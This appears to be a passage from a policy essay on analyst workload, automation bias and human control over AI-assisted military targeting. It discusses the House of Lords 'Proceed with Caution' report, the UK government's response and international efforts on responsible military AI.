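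For future tests, the proposal recommends asking people whether they felt in control, checking whether they had enough expertise, time and situation awareness, and asking afterwards whether the team's decisions were ethically appropriate. The second check is the most useful for limiting workload. The other two rely on people's own impressions, and an operator who trusts bad software may feel fully in control.

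### Automate, slow down or hand over the decision

Some designers want software to do routine work, such as plotting routes, sorting files and identifying obvious objects, so that an analyst can concentrate on difficult cases. She might agree with her commander, for example, that the software will identify radar stations and she will identify vehicles. But work that seems routine can settle a moral question in advance. As van Diggelen and colleagues point out, software that only sorts contacts into friendly and hostile may lead someone further down the chain to use force. A commander can also use the saved time for more targets, so automation protects the analyst's judgement only if somebody reserves that time for it.

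Slowing the process down would protect the time operators have for judgement. Dorsey (2025) warns in *Proportionality under Pressure* that decision-support systems could reduce proportionality to a calculation, especially at high speed. One of Dorsey's examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which an officer needed a superior's approval. The US military used these values to determine when to refer decisions upwards, not to define what was lawful, and had dropped them from its doctrine by 2018.

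A number like this can still influence what people consider acceptable. If the cut-off is ten and software predicts nine deaths, a hurried officer may conclude that the strike is acceptable because nine is below ten. The law requires the officer to consider whether nine deaths would be excessive for this target, and whether another weapon or a later strike could avoid them. A cut-off does at least make an officer stop when the number is high, whereas a busy officer without one might not stop at all.

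Dorsey accepts that these tools can sometimes help protect civilians, but objects to letting them replace judgement. An armed force could act on this concern by adding points where a person must stop and reconsider, or by limiting how many targets each analyst receives in an hour.

The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that military technology can give operators a sense of superhuman perception, and with it an illusion of moral certainty. If so, giving analysts more time may not be enough, because those who feel certain have no reason to use it. They might use it better if their task were to find evidence against the strike.

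Commanders object that the enemy will not slow down. This is a strong argument against one limit for every operation, since a delay in missile defence could kill the people under attack. It is much weaker for a strike on a building that has been on a target list for years. A limit of 20 targets an hour could apply to planned strikes without applying to missile defence.

The opposite response is to let machines decide more, at least where they would make fewer mistakes. But if machines are compared only with overloaded people, a staff shortage becomes a reason to remove staff. Suppose an overloaded analyst wrongly approves ten of every 100 unlawful targets and software would approve six. Handing over the decision would prevent four wrongful attacks. But if the analyst would approve only two with enough time, adding a second analyst would be better, because it would prevent eight.

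The case for machines is strongest when no amount of staffing would give a person enough time to decide, as when a missile is seconds away from a ship. People can then control the system by choosing where and when to switch it on. For more complicated decisions, van Diggelen and colleagues discuss machines with a computational model of morality. They consider the technology immature, but suggest that humans might count as indirectly controlling its decisions if its values came from people. That control would be weak, because the people who supplied the values would have known nothing about the particular building or the family inside it.

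In 2023 legal experts and software engineers told a House of Lords committee that AI systems could not judge whether an attack was proportionate and probably never would be able to, according to Computer Weekly's *AI can never be given control over combat decisions Lords told*. AI has improved greatly since then, so that prediction now looks less certain. Even if the software were accurate, it would still be unclear who should answer for its decisions.

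### The House of Lords report and the government's reply

The committee published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. The committee's summary, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), called for human control at every stage of an autonomous weapon's life, from design to use, to preserve human moral agency and keep the weapon's use lawful. The committee thought the right amount of control would depend on factors such as the system's complexity, the operator's training, and where and for how long the system was used. The summary also warned that shorter decision times could lead to misunderstanding and escalation, but it made this warning only about nuclear weapons.

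Committee members had also asked about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines' recommendations. In a transcript published by UK Parliament, one member raised the evidence for it and admitted to sometimes following a satnav despite doubting it. Unlike a driver, who can usually turn round, an analyst who doubts a target needs time to check it before the attack.

In February 2024, the UK Government agreed in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* that nobody can transfer responsibility for using weapons to a machine. It also promised to keep humans involved throughout a system's life, to a degree that suits the context. For example, a fast defensive system or a battle at sea might justify more autonomy than fighting in a city.

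This approach could help overloaded operators because it recognises that people far from the screen also exercise control. The government's examples include "setting system parameters" during use, and one of those parameters could be the number of recommendations an hour. But earlier involvement could make the last check look less important than it is, even though a lawyer who approved the software two years ago can't notice that a bus has just stopped beside the target.

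The committee also wanted operators trained well enough to have the "confidence and capacity" to override a system. The government agreed, and said it was exploring licences and regular recertification for military AI operators. Training can give operators the confidence to override a machine, but they also need time to work out when they should. A licence would be more useful if it recorded the workload at which the operator passed the test, so that commanders would know when they were assigning more than that.

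The government said that it assigns accountability for safety through "duty holding", a system in which named people are responsible for managing risks to life. The ministry could do the same for workload by naming a duty holder in each targeting cell, with the power to add staff or slow the flow of targets. This would reduce what philosophers call the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of blaming any one person for a group's actions.

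The government rejected the committee's proposed definitions of autonomous weapons. It feared that campaigners would treat any official definition as a starting point for a ban, which it considered a threat to British defence interests. The committee's definition of "partially" autonomous weapons included systems with some decision-making autonomy in identifying or classifying targets. Depending on how officials read it, that definition could have covered some of the software that fills an analyst's queue.

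The government also promised the guidance that became JSP 936. Two months later, a speaker in the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024) was still asking the government for its assessment of AI targeting systems under the law of armed conflict.

### International texts

International talks have focused on lethal autonomous weapons, which leaves out many overloaded operators. Dorsey quotes a November 2024 draft that defines such a weapon as one that can identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". An analyst who approves each target after 20 seconds has intervened, so the software she uses would probably fall outside the definition.

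The debate has since widened beyond autonomous weapons. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits this to a series of summits on responsible military AI and says that a General Assembly resolution of December 2024 widened the debate further. In June 2025 SIPRI (2025), a Swedish peace research institute, compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems for targeting, including their legal problems and the risk of unintended harm. The Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), which the Dutch foreign ministry set up, covered military AI more generally in *Responsible by Design* (2025).

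Dorsey writes that commanders often have to make legal and ethical judgements under "intense pressure and time constraints". The paper is part of a series of expert notes for the same commission. The British Foreign Office paid for the series, and the notes do not represent the commission's views.

Expert reports and General Assembly resolutions do not oblige states to limit operators' workload. A binding limit would have to come from a treaty, from national rules, or from how courts and military lawyers interpret the duties in Additional Protocol I. Such a limit could require an armed force to test, before using a system, how many recommendations one person can judge properly, and to stay below that number except in emergencies.

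Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) also calls for accessible ways to obtain remedy and redress after harm involving military AI. States could design these so that a family receives compensation without first proving whether the analyst, the commander or the designer was at fault. To find out whether overload contributed to the harm, investigators would still need records of how many targets the analyst had to judge that day and how long she spent on each.
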